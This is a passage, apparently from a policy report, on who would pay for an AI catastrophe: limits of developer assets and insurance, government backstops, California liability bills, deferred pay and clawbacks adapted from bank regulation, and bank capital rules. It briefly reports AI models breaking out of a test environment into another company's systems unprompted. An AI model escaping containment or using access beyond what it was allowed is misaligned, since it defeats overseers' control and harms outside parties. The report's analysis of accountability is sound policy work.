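Ryan Baker allows for this by assuming that an $800 billion company would go bankrupt once it owed $400 billion. He then treats $400 billion as the most the company can lose, which seems to be a mistake because the owners still lose the whole $800 billion, though half of it never reaches the victims. It is clearer to use *V* for what the owners lose and a smaller number, *A*, for the assets that a court could sell. The victims together receive at most min(*A*, *D*).

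Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of June, plus the proceeds of its public offering, came to about $210 billion. It rents much of its computing power, so it has fewer chips to sell than its size suggests. It might also be able to sell its models, though perhaps not the one that caused the disaster. The $210 billion would pay victims of the $5 trillion attack about 4 cents for each dollar they lost.

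The victims would also have to share whatever Anthropic could pay with its other creditors. In an American bankruptcy, people with claims for damages generally rank alongside unsecured lenders and suppliers, and behind lenders who hold collateral. Anthropic's suppliers would claim compensation for some of its $900.9 billion in long-term commitments. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit. These claims matter most in a smaller disaster. If the damage were $500 billion and the other creditors claimed $400 billion, the victims would get about 23 cents on the dollar instead of 42.

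### What insurance covers

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face (Insurance Journal, 2025). Even $300 million is 0.006 percent of $5 trillion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers", according to PYMNTS.

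OpenAI has discussed insuring itself through a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can set money aside before a disaster, but the money still comes from OpenAI and its investors. EconoFact reports that Anthropic was using some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even that claim, which was tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

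A year later, developers still could not buy much cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in describing a shortage, but Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

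Insurers are also withdrawing cover for AI that they did not intend to provide. A business usually buys a general liability policy, which pays when the business injures someone or damages property. Many of these policies do not mention AI, so they may cover harm from it by default. In July 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI risks. By then they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That figure counts filings with state regulators, not businesses that have lost cover. By November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and most businesses had not checked theirs (Lucas (2026), *Why your clients probably aren’t covered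 for AI*).

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they also matter to the victims of a disaster. Someone who cannot collect from a bankrupt developer might sue the utility or software supplier that deployed the model. If that company's insurance excludes AI, the company may go bankrupt as well.

Insurers have good reason to be wary of covering AI systems. They can cover thousands of houses because the houses rarely burn down on the same day. But over 80 percent of businesses' AI deployments depend on three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), so one fault could produce claims everywhere at once. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and AI changes faster than claims accumulate. The report nevertheless argues that policies worth billions could be available by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.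 Its lead author works for an AI insurance start-up and may be optimistic. Even if such policies become available, they would cover a very small part of a trillion-dollar disaster. For the worst cases, the report proposes other arrangements, including a fund owned by the developers and a government backstop.

Insurers could also make a disaster worse by withdrawing coverage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers withdrew in the same way. A bankruptcy court would divide the developer's assets among those who had won their claims, but most people who lost work in the slowdown would have no claim.

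### The government as insurer of last resort

The next possible payer is the government, and Sam Altman has said he expects it to fill that role. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on stage in October 2025 (transcript in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Cowen said that the US government insures nuclear power plants and asked whether AI companies would end up in the same position. (Nuclear plants in fact rely first on private insurers and the industry itself.) Altman answered that when something gets big enough, "the federal government is kind of the insurer of last resort", whether or not this is written down. He expected the same for AI because its economic impact would be so large. But he did not expect the government to issue the insurance policies, and when Cowen said he feared it would become the insurer of first resort,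 Altman said he didn't want that either.

Three weeks later, during the "backstop" argument, critics took the remark as a request for a bailout. Altman said he had meant a catastrophe so large that only a government could deal with it, such as a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure by someone misusing AI. He repeated that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies.

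His explanation fits Cowen's question about nuclear accidents better than it fits his own answer, which gave financial crises as the example of the government stepping in. The remark reads more like a prediction than a request, and the prediction is probably right. But unlike an ordinary insurer, a government that pays only after the event doesn't charge a premium or turn away careless customers, so the expectation of its help gives the developer no reason to be careful.

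Altman also did not say whom the government would pay. In 2008 it mostly paid people who held contracts. AIG owed particular sums to particular banks and, backed by public money, paid many of them in full. Lenders could also pressure the government to act by withdrawing their money from other banks. The victims of an AI disaster would have no contract with the developer and no agreed sum, and they could not start a bank run. No one has promised them compensation comparable to what creditors received in the bank rescues.

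The victims of an AI catastrophe would have votes and public sympathy, so the American government would very likely pay them something. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September, Congress set up a compensation fund that eventually paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead. The same law limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they already had, and most people who accepted money from the fund gave up their right to sue the airlines. Congress could protect an AI developer in the same way while compensating its victims.

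The fund worked partly because $7 billion is a small sum for the federal government. The $5 trillion in Ball's example is about as much as the government collects in taxes in a year. It could borrow a good part of that, as it did during the pandemic, but it would probably leave many losses uncovered. An engineered epidemic would also spread to other countries, where people would have a much weaker claim on American taxpayers.

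"Public losses" therefore means something different here than it did in 2008. Some of the loss might fall on taxpayers, but much of it would stay with the people who suffered it, such as a family that lost someone in the epidemic or the owner of a shop that closed after a month without power. The developer doesn't pay in either case, so its incentive is the same, but the victims are much worse off if nobody compensates them.

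### Lawsuits and liability shields

Victims have to win in court before they can collect from the developer. Under ordinary American negligence law, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. The developer could answer that a criminal carried out the attack, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the criminal could have used a rival's model. Courts also tend to reject claims for purely financial losses from people who suffered no injury or property damage. If *q* is the chance that the developer has to pay, its expected loss from lawsuits falls to *p* × *q* × min(*V*, *D*). With *q* at one half, the $8 billion in the example becomes $4 billion.

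Under a California law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (GovBuddy, *AB 316*). The company can still dispute whether it caused the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable. An earlier bill would have gone further and held developers accountable for "critical harm", such as damage of at least $500 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The law professor Katharina Pistor wrote in Project Syndicate (2024) that the returns from AI would once again stay private while the public bore any future costs.

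A liability shield lowers *q* by law. California considered one in SB 813, but legislators weakened it and then removed it before Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit over harm from AI |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification by a private body defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, and the victim may try to prove otherwise |
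| September 2026, as signed | An audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The first version of California's SB 813 would have brought the expected loss from lawsuits close to zero for any certified system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in its analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), that immunity weakens the reason to take care and forces injured people to absorb losses for which they are not responsible. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the private certifiers. By May, certification created only a presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators then deleted that presumption too, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

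The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), grants no immunity. It sets up a system for recognising independent auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Under one clause, an audit may still help a developer in court, though the law firm briefing in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the clause's exact meaning unclear. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the clause because it feared that companies would feel forced to buy audits as protection against lawsuits. It asked legislators to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove negligence, but they did not. The pressure to buy audits may be the most useful thing about the clause, provided the audits are good.

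Some people suspect that AI developers will ask Washington for the protection California refused. In RedState, Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests that developers' leaders now warn of danger and call for regulation in order to get it, though he admits that the evidence is scant. He compares such protection with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created after lawsuits threatened the supply of vaccines. That programme shields manufacturers, but it also gives injured people a fund they can claim from. An AI shield without such a fund would take away victims' right to sue and give them nothing in return. The White House's November request that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents is closer to a shield without a fund, if its critics describe it correctly.

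### Is losing the whole company penalty enough?

The economist Dean Baker thinks AI developers already have plenty to fear from causing a disaster. In *The Big Whine*, published in The National Memo, he sets human extinction aside as unlikely and considers smaller disasters, such as an AI system destroying a bank's records, seizing control of a city's traffic lights or misdirecting aircraft. He expects that lawsuits would bankrupt the company responsible, its top executives might face criminal charges, and investors would abandon the other AI developers too. If AI executives really believe their own warnings, he says, they can shut their companies down, but he suspects they want the government to protect them from liability.

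The formula already includes bankruptcy, since losing the whole company means losing *V*, which accounts for the $8 billion in the example. A precaution that removed the 1 percent risk would be worth up to $8 billion to the company and up to $50 billion to society. Dean Baker is right about every precaution that costs less than $8 billion, which probably includes almost any single safety test. He is wrong about those that cost between $8 billion and $50 billion, and a long delay could easily fall in that range. Anthropic's revenue was about $18 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a delay that lost it half its sales for nine months would cost $27 billion. Even at its December value, the company would not rationally pay that much.

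His argument works best for his own examples. Wrecked bank records or a day of traffic accidents would probably do less damage than a large AI developer is worth. If courts held the developer responsible, it would face the full cost, and the formula would give no gap. Families and at least one state are already testing whether courts will hold developers responsible. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over a teenager's death from an overdose and another from Florida, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

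The formula leaves out the threat of prison, which an executive cannot insure against or escape by selling her shares early. Suppose a founder owns 2 percent of the $800 billion company, a stake worth $16 billion, and would give up an equal sum to stay out of prison. If a disaster made conviction certain, she would let the company spend up to $16 billion on the precaution instead of $8 billion. If the chance of conviction were one in four, her limit would be $10 billion. Both limits are below the $50 billion that the precaution would be worth to society.

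American courts sent almost no senior bankers to prison over the 2008 crisis, and some AI cases would be harder to prosecute. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human telling them to. The main US law on computer crime punishes intentional access without permission. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company is liable under that law when an autonomous agent did the hacking. California bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but that ban won't settle the question because it applies to civil claims for harm.

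Executives care about more than making money and avoiding prison. Anthropic has delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). The delay may reflect concern for other people, or a belief that the risk is well above 1 percent. It is hard to explain if the company only wants protection from lawsuits, although a delay can also impress regulators and investors.

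Dean Baker's prediction that one company's disaster would ruin the others may explain the warnings better than his own theory does. If he is right, a careful developer could lose everything because of a careless rival, and shutting itself down would not make that rival safer. The careful developer would therefore have a selfish reason to want strict rules for the whole industry, even with no hope of a liability shield.

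## Deferring pay and taking it back

When a company cannot pay for the damage it has done, a court can bankrupt it, but the executives and staff usually keep what they have earned. After 2008, regulators tried to make sure that bankers' pay could be withheld or taken back until the results of their decisions were known. Lawmakers could extend the idea to AI developers, though many of the details would have to change.

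The simplest version is deferral, in which a bank awards a bonus now and pays it years later if the results hold up. If they don't, the bank can cancel the deferred bonus (malus) and recover pay the banker has already received (clawback). Malus is much easier to carry out, because the bank keeps the money. To claw pay back, it may have to sue someone who has already spent it.

A bank's rules must specify who decides on a forfeiture, what triggers it and how many years of pay it covers. The board usually decides, often through the committee that approved the bonus and is reluctant to admit a mistake. The trigger can be as narrow as an error in the accounts or as broad as a serious failure of risk management.

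### What deferral does to the trader's choice

With yearly bonuses of 10 percent of the profit, the trader could expect $12.9 million over five years from his $1 billion position, which earned $30 million in a good year and had a 5 percent chance each year of losing everything. Now suppose that the bank holds back every bonus until the end of the fifth year and cancels them all if the position fails. He gets $15 million if all five years are good and nothing otherwise:

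0.95⁵ × 15 = 11.6 million dollars.

A safe position that earns the bank $25 million a year would pay him $12.5 million over the same period. Replacing yearly bonuses with deferred ones changes his preference from the risky position to the safe one.

But it does so only because the safe position earns nearly as much. If the best safe position earned $20 million a year, it would pay him $10 million, and he would still choose the risky one. Bank rules also usually hold back only part of a bonus, which weakens the effect.

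| Part of each bonus held back until year five | Value of the risky position to the trader | He prefers a safe position that earns the bank more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.9 million | $25.8 million a year |
| 60 percent | $12.1 million | $24.2 million a year |
| All | $11.6 million | $23.2 million a year |

Even full deferral therefore changes his decision only if the best safe position earns about $23 million to $26 million a year. Below that range, he still takes a position that loses the bank $97 million on average.

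Deferral is weak here because the trader can lose only what the bank has paid him. Deferral lowers his expected pay by $1.3 million, while the bank's expected loss from a disaster is $226 million. Since his bonus cannot fall below zero, a bad position is always worth more to him than no position. A longer wait helps somewhat. If he ran the position for ten years and the bank held every bonus until the end, he would accept a safe position earning $18 million a year. But few people would take a job that paid no bonus for ten years.

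### The rules since 2008

The United States has clawback rules for listed companies, but has never finished its rules for bankers' pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, lets the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recover a year of bonuses and profits from selling company shares from a company's chief executive and finance chief. This applies only if the company had to correct its accounts because of misconduct, though the misconduct need not be theirs. The SEC's Rule 10D-1 goes further by making listed companies recover excess pay from current and former executives after a material correction to the accounts, whoever was at fault. Congress ordered this rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but regulators did not make it binding on companies until 2023.

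Rule 10D-1 would not recover the trader's pay, even if he were an executive. The rule recovers only the pay that executives received because the accounts were wrong, and the bank correctly reported both its profits in the good years and its loss in the bad one. The rule does not address pay for taking a risk that has yet to go wrong.

In Section 956 of Dodd-Frank, Congress told six regulators to ban bonus schemes that encourage excessive risk at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The regulators proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but did not finish them. Some of them revived the 2016 version in May 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join, and ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that the proposal could not advance without those two agencies. In March 2025 the FDIC (2025), which insures American bank deposits and winds up failed banks, withdrew its staff's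 authority to publish the proposal. According to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), the SEC moved the rule to its long-term list that September.

Britain has gone much further. By 2016 it required banks to defer at least 40 percent of a senior banker's bonus, or 60 percent of a large one, and to wait seven years before paying the last instalment. Banks also had to be able to claw bonuses back for at least seven years. In October 2025 the regulators cut the longest deferral to four years and let payments begin after one year instead of three.

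Since 2016 Britain has also required each senior manager at a bank to have a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators can fine managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the administrative burden of this system.

The European Union limited the size of bonuses instead. Since 2014, a senior banker's bonus cannot exceed one year's fixed pay, or two years' if shareholders agree. Britain dropped this cap in 2023. A cap gives bankers less to gain from a gamble, but it works against deferral, because banks tend to raise salaries to make up for smaller bonuses, and they can't cancel a salary they have already paid.

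| Rule or proposal | Whose pay | Trigger | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US | Chief executive and finance chief | Accounts corrected because of misconduct | 1 year |
| Rule 10D-1, US | Current and former executives | Accounts corrected, with or without fault | 3 years |
| UK clawback | Senior bankers and others who take large risks | Misconduct, serious error or failure of risk management | At least 7 years |
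| RECOUP bill, US, never enacted | Senior executives responsible for a bank's failure | The failure | 2 years |
| Logue and colleagues' proposal, US | Bank executives who were negligent | Failure or an emergency rescue | 5 years' total pay or more |

The evidence that such rules make banks safer is weak. *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers* (Logue, Thomas and Zhang, 2026) cites several studies finding that companies that adopted clawbacks took less risk, and that stricter clawbacks were associated with better risk management. But these companies chose to adopt clawbacks, and cautious boards are more likely to do so. Companies also rarely use their clawbacks, so any effect must come mostly from the threat of using them.

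The European cap is a somewhat better test, since banks could not choose whether it applied. The economists Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found that banks raised fixed pay to make up for it. They found no fall in risk at the banks, though they called their evidence only suggestive.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank in California, which failed on 10 March 2023, had invested its depositors' money heavily in long-term government bonds and mortgage securities. These usually pay a little more than short-term bonds but lose value when interest rates rise. Like the trader, the bank stood to gain a little in most years and lose a lot in a bad one. When rates rose, it lost at least $4.52 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC*. Its mostly uninsured depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

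The Federal Reserve (2023) called Silicon Valley Bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and also blamed its own supervisors for acting too weakly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Fed criticised the bank for tying executives' pay too closely to short-term profit and the share price, with no incentives for managing risk. Between 2018 and 2021 the parent company's profit doubled and its share price nearly tripled. In court in July 2026, Gregory Becker, the chief executive, acknowledged that he had received multimillion-dollar payouts and sold nearly $30 million of shares while regulators were lowering the bank's rating for risk management (Atkins, 2026, *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told*).

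A clawback based on corrected accounts would have changed nothing, because the bank had disclosed the falling value of its bonds. Section 956 might have helped a little. For a bank of that size, the 2016 version would have deferred half of the top executives' bonuses for three years, so part of the bonuses from the boom could still have been cancelled in March 2023. It would not have applied to the money from Becker's share sales. The absence of such a rule does not explain the failure by itself, since thousands of American banks operated without one and only a few failed that spring.

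Legal action against the people responsible has also been slow. In January 2025 the FDIC sued 17 former executives and directors of Silicon Valley Bank. Besides the bonds, it objected to a "grossly imprudent" dividend of $294 million that the bank paid its parent less than three months before it failed (Claims Journal's *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025)). The case was still pending at the end of August 2026, nearly three and a half years after the failure.

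In a related case that moved faster, the parent company's successor sought to recover $1.7 billion from the FDIC, which argued that the parent's executives had ruined the bank. On 28 August 2026, after a 12-day trial, Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed that the executives had been negligent and rejected the claim. According to Banking Dive, she found that they took excessive risks to benefit the parent, against the bank's interests. The ruling cost the parent's creditors money but did not order any executive to repay a bonus.

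When the FDIC settles with bank executives, their insurers usually pay. Logue and colleagues cite nearly 1,000 FDIC settlements with executives, directors and other professionals since 2008, but explain that the agency tends to pursue cases in which a liability policy will cover the cost. This helps the agency recover its money but does little to deter other executives. The sums are also small. The FDIC's *2025 Professional Liability Program Annual Report* shows that claims against directors and officers brought in $4.38 million that year, most of it from the estate of one bank's former chief executive.

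### Making bankers lose more than a bonus

Logue and colleagues want a penalty that executives would actually pay. If a bank failed, or survived only because the government rescued it from its own difficulties, any executive whose negligence had substantially raised the risk of failure would owe up to five years' total pay. Gross negligence or crime would triple the penalty. Executives could not insure against it or escape it by leaving the bank. Logue and colleagues chose five years as a starting point because that is about the average length of an American business cycle.

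The proposal covers executives, but the same penalty can be calculated for the trader. A disaster would have to cost him $57 million to make his position unattractive. Five years of bonuses come to $15 million, and triple that is $45 million. If he also earned a salary of $800,000 a year, the triple penalty would be $57 million. So the proposal could deter him in theory, but only if he had that much money and a court was certain to find him grossly negligent.

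No executive has enough money to cover the losses from a bank's collapse, so Logue and colleagues prefer negligence to strict liability, under which an executive pays after a failure even if she was careful. Suppose an executive can pay at most $20 million. Protecting the bank against rising interest rates would cost her $500,000 in lost bonus and cut the chance of failure from 5 percent to 3 percent. Under strict liability, that precaution reduces her expected penalty by 2 percent of $20 million, or $400,000, so she doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, she owes nothing if she takes the precaution. Avoiding a 5 percent chance of losing $20 million is worth $1 million to her, so she takes it.

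This advantage disappears if she has to pay only for failures that the precaution would have prevented. Her expected penalty if she skips the precaution is then $400,000 again. Logue and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which other scholars had raised. They would ask only whether her negligence made a failure substantially more likely, and they accept that this is less strict than the usual legal test of causation.

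Defenders of bankers object mainly to strict liability. The RECOUP bill of 2023 would have let the FDIC recover up to two years' pay from senior executives responsible for a bank's failure. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises large banks, called this clawback unnecessary and unwise in *Strict liability for bank leadership* (2024). In *Exec Liability Bill For Failed Banks Is Unnecessary, Unwise*, Guynn, Gocaj and Tynes (2024) asked Congress to at least require negligence or gross negligence. Logue and colleagues also worry that strict liability would drive good candidates away from banking, since careful executives sometimes run banks that fail. But they think gross negligence is too hard to prove to deter anyone. The Silicon Valley Bank trial supports them on this, because the judge applied the ordinary negligence standard to the bank's officers and reached a clear finding. The former finance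 chief's admission of "excessive risks" under the bank's own definition helped (Atkins (2026), in *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*).

American law once made bank owners risk more than they had invested. From the 1860s until the 1930s, shareholders of a failed national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Many states had similar rules for state-chartered banks. Congress abandoned this "double liability" after the Depression had forced many small shareholders to pay and federal insurance had begun to protect depositors.

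There is fairly good evidence that personal liability made bankers more careful. The economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks in the 1860s and 1870s, when new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less to lose, and their banks borrowed more and lost more in the depression of the 1870s than those of bankers who had married earlier. A wedding date has little to do with skill at banking, so this is better evidence than a comparison of banks that chose different pay schemes. A later study of about 4,200 state banks in the Great Depression found that those with limited liability got into trouble 29 percent more often than those whose shareholders had extra liability.

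Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that a large personal stake did not help banks in 2008, but the stakes they measured were mostly shares, which also gave the chief executive more to gain from a successful gamble. Double liability increased only the potential loss. If that difference explains why the results differ, a penalty is more useful than a requirement to hold more shares. However, the New England banks were small enough that their managers' personal wealth was significant relative to the bank's losses. That is no longer true at a large bank, and it is even less true at an AI developer.

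### Adapting the tools to AI developers

Anthropic already needs a clawback policy, because Rule 10D-1 applies to companies listed on American exchanges. But the rule requires a company to recover pay only after it corrects its accounts, which an AI catastrophe would not require, and it does not cover shares that employees earn by staying at the company. Lawmakers would need a different rule to recover pay after a catastrophe. Logue and colleagues wrote only about banks, so the adaptation that follows is this report's own.

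The hardest part is deciding what counts as failure. Regulators close a failed bank on a known date, but an AI developer can do great harm while its business does well. One possible trigger is damage to outsiders above a fixed amount, such as the $500 million in the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Like any trigger, it would work only if the disaster left someone to enforce it. A court might also need years to decide whether the developer's system caused the damage, so the company would have to hold the pay until the case ended.

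The threat of losing deferred pay would be stronger if near misses counted as disasters, just as Logue and colleagues count a rescued bank as a failed one. Suppose the manager who approves a new model has $5 million in deferred pay, and the release carries a 1 percent chance of disaster and a separate 10 percent chance of a serious near miss, such as a model breaking out of a test environment. Her expected loss is $50,000 if she forfeits the pay only after a disaster, and $550,000 if she also forfeits it after a near miss.

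Negligence would be harder to judge at an AI developer than at a bank. Logue and colleagues expect courts to compare an executive with her peers at thousands of other banks, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and they could all be careless in the same way. A court could ask whether the developer broke its own published safety limits, as the finance chief's admission allowed the court to do in the Silicon Valley Bank trial. Developers would then have a reason to write vague limits, so an outside body would have to set or at least approve them.

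A negligence rule also doesn't penalize executives for choosing a dangerous activity if they carry it out carefully. Logue and colleagues accept this for banks because the economy needs banking. That argument is weaker for an AI developer deciding whether to build a much more capable model. If nobody yet knows how to make such a model safe, an executive could take every reasonable precaution, still leave a large risk, and owe nothing.

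#### How long to hold the pay

A four-year deferral would cover the earlier example of a model built in 2027 that does serious damage in 2029. But if a disaster were equally likely in each of the ten years after a release, a four-year deferral would end before 60 percent of the possible disasters, and a seven-year deferral before 30 percent. Longer deferral is expensive, because an employee who values next year's money 10 percent less than this year's would want about $1.52 in four years, or $2.09 in seven, in place of a dollar today.

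Copied models are a harder case. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall stolen weights. The stolen copy might cause harm ten years later, after several strangers have modified it.

Treating the theft itself as the failure would therefore make more sense. If thieves copied the weights because an executive had neglected security, she would forfeit her pay then, even if no one had yet used the copy to do harm. The company would need to hold her pay only long enough to discover the theft. This does not work for weights that a developer publishes on purpose, as Meta has done with several models. Regulators would then do better to review the decision before publication than to hold back pay for decades.

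#### People who leave

Researchers often move between AI developers, and a rival that wants one badly enough will replace the pay she gives up by leaving. British banks did the same for new employees who lost bonuses, so in 2017 regulators began requiring that the replacement bonus be subject to forfeiture for misconduct at the old bank. AI developers would need a similar rule, or their staff could escape a forfeiture by changing jobs.

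Someone who leaves should not lose deferred pay merely for leaving. Otherwise, an employee who resigns because she thinks a model is unsafe would lose money for doing so, as Daniel Kokotajlo expected to when he left OpenAI. A fairer rule would pay her on the original date unless a decision she took part in had led to a failure. It could also protect anyone who had objected to the decision in writing at the time. Some people would probably object to everything as a precaution, so the objection would have to contain a specific warning.

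#### Hiding incidents

A disaster is hard to hide, but a near miss may be known only to the people who would lose money by reporting it. Suppose a manager forfeits $5 million if she reports a near miss and has a 30 percent chance of being caught if she hides it. The penalty for hiding it must then exceed $16.7 million to deter her, so triple the forfeiture, or $15 million, would be too little. In general, a triple penalty discourages hiding only if the chance of discovery is better than one in three.

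Aviation has dealt with this by protecting people who report their own mistakes. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots promptly report to a confidential programme run by NASA. An AI rule could reduce the forfeiture for a prompt report instead of waiving it. Suppose the manager loses $1 million if she reports a near miss, and $15 million if she hides it and someone finds out. Hiding it would cost her $4.5 million on average, so she reports it. Her expected loss from approving the release is $150,000, which is below $550,000 but three times what it would be if she forfeited pay only for disasters. If an early release would raise her bonus by $100,000, the expected loss is enough to make her wait for the tests.

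This works because she loses little pay by waiting, just as deferral changed the trader's mind only when a safe position paid nearly as well. That condition may hold more often at AI developers than at banks. A developer that delays a release for testing can usually still sell the model afterwards, so for many employees the safe choice may cost only a small part of a bonus.

#### Founders

Founders have far more at stake in their shares than in their pay. Dario Amodei's salary and new share awards for 2025 came to about $14 million. Five years at that rate would be $70 million, and a penalty of triple that would be $210 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $26 billion of Anthropic shares he holds. A penalty based on pay would hardly affect his decisions.

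A rule for founders would have to cover the money they make from selling shares, as the RECOUP bill would have done for bankers. In the earlier example, taking back the proceeds of early sales would only raise the founder's threshold for releasing a model early from 1.4 to 2.0 percent of the company's value, while the public's was 15.6 percent. To match the public's threshold, she would have to lose all her shares and also pay a penalty of nearly seven times their value, which almost no founder could afford.

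## Requiring companies to hold money or insurance against losses

No executive is rich enough to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. Regulators can instead require the company to set money aside in advance or to buy insurance. Banks face a version of the first rule, called a capital requirement, and nuclear power stations face the second. People have proposed adapting both for AI developers.

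### How bank capital works

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that came from its owners. The bank can lend this money out along with the money it has borrowed, rather than keeping it as cash in a vault.

A safe loan needs less capital behind it than a risky one, so regulators give each kind of asset a risk weight. They base the weight largely on how often that kind of asset has caused losses. A government bond usually has a weight of zero, an ordinary American mortgage 50 percent and a loan to a company 100 percent. A bank with $100 of each has $300 of assets but $150 of risk-weighted assets.

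Under Basel III, the international standard that regulators agreed after the crisis, owners must fund at least 7 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, made up of a 4.5 percent minimum and a 2.5 percent buffer. A bank that dips into the buffer has to limit dividends and bonuses. For the bank above, 7 percent is $10.50, compared with $3 under the equivalent pre-2008 minimum of 2 percent. The world's largest banks need up to 3.5 percentage points more than the 7 percent. Basel III also requires capital of at least 3 percent of all assets, whatever their weights, in case the weights are wrong.

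The largest global banks must issue loss-absorbing debt as well as hold capital. International rules require the two together to equal at least 18 percent of risk-weighted assets, not counting additional capital buffers. Unlike depositors, the holders of this debt can't pull their money out in a panic. They also know from the start that they will pay if the bank fails, so they have a reason to charge a reckless bank more interest.

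In the United States, a large bank's capital buffer depends on a yearly stress test. The Federal Reserve estimates how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and requires a bigger buffer for banks that would lose more. In late 2025, the eight largest American banks needed capital equal to roughly 8 to 12 percent of their risk-weighted assets.

These rules are changing. According to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), American regulators dropped a controversial 2023 plan in March 2026 and proposed a new framework. In September the Federal Reserve Board (2026) changed the stress test to make it more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile. It will ask for public comment on the scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The vote was 6 to 1, according to Campbell's *Fed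 finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). Michael Barr, who voted against, warned that the test would become significantly weaker, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. Publishing a test beforehand risks letting banks arrange their assets to pass it.

### Paying for losses and preventing them

Capital provides money to cover a loss and gives the owners more to lose. These two effects can differ greatly in size. The imaginary bank from the start of the comparison held a position that earned $1 in a normal year and had a 2 percent chance of losing $60. The table varies only how much of each $100 came from the owners, and assumes that lenders expect a rescue.

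| Owners' money | Owners' loss in a disaster | Loss left for others | Owners' average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3 | $57 | $0.92 |
| $10 | $10 | $50 | $0.78 |
| $20 | $20 | $40 | $0.58 |
| $49 | $49 | $11 | $0 |

With $10 of capital instead of $3, the owners pay more than three times as much of the loss, but they still want the position. They would turn it down only if they had funded about half of it themselves. Loss-absorbing debt has much the same effect as capital. If the bank has $10 of each, the bondholders will want about 20 cents a year for their 2 percent chance of losing $10, which leaves the owners an average gain of 58 cents, the same as if they had put in $20.

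Capital does more to discourage ordinary gambles, where the possible loss isn't much larger than the capital itself. In the earlier example of a guaranteed bank, raising the owners' stake from 5 to 15 made them refuse a bet that could lose 20.

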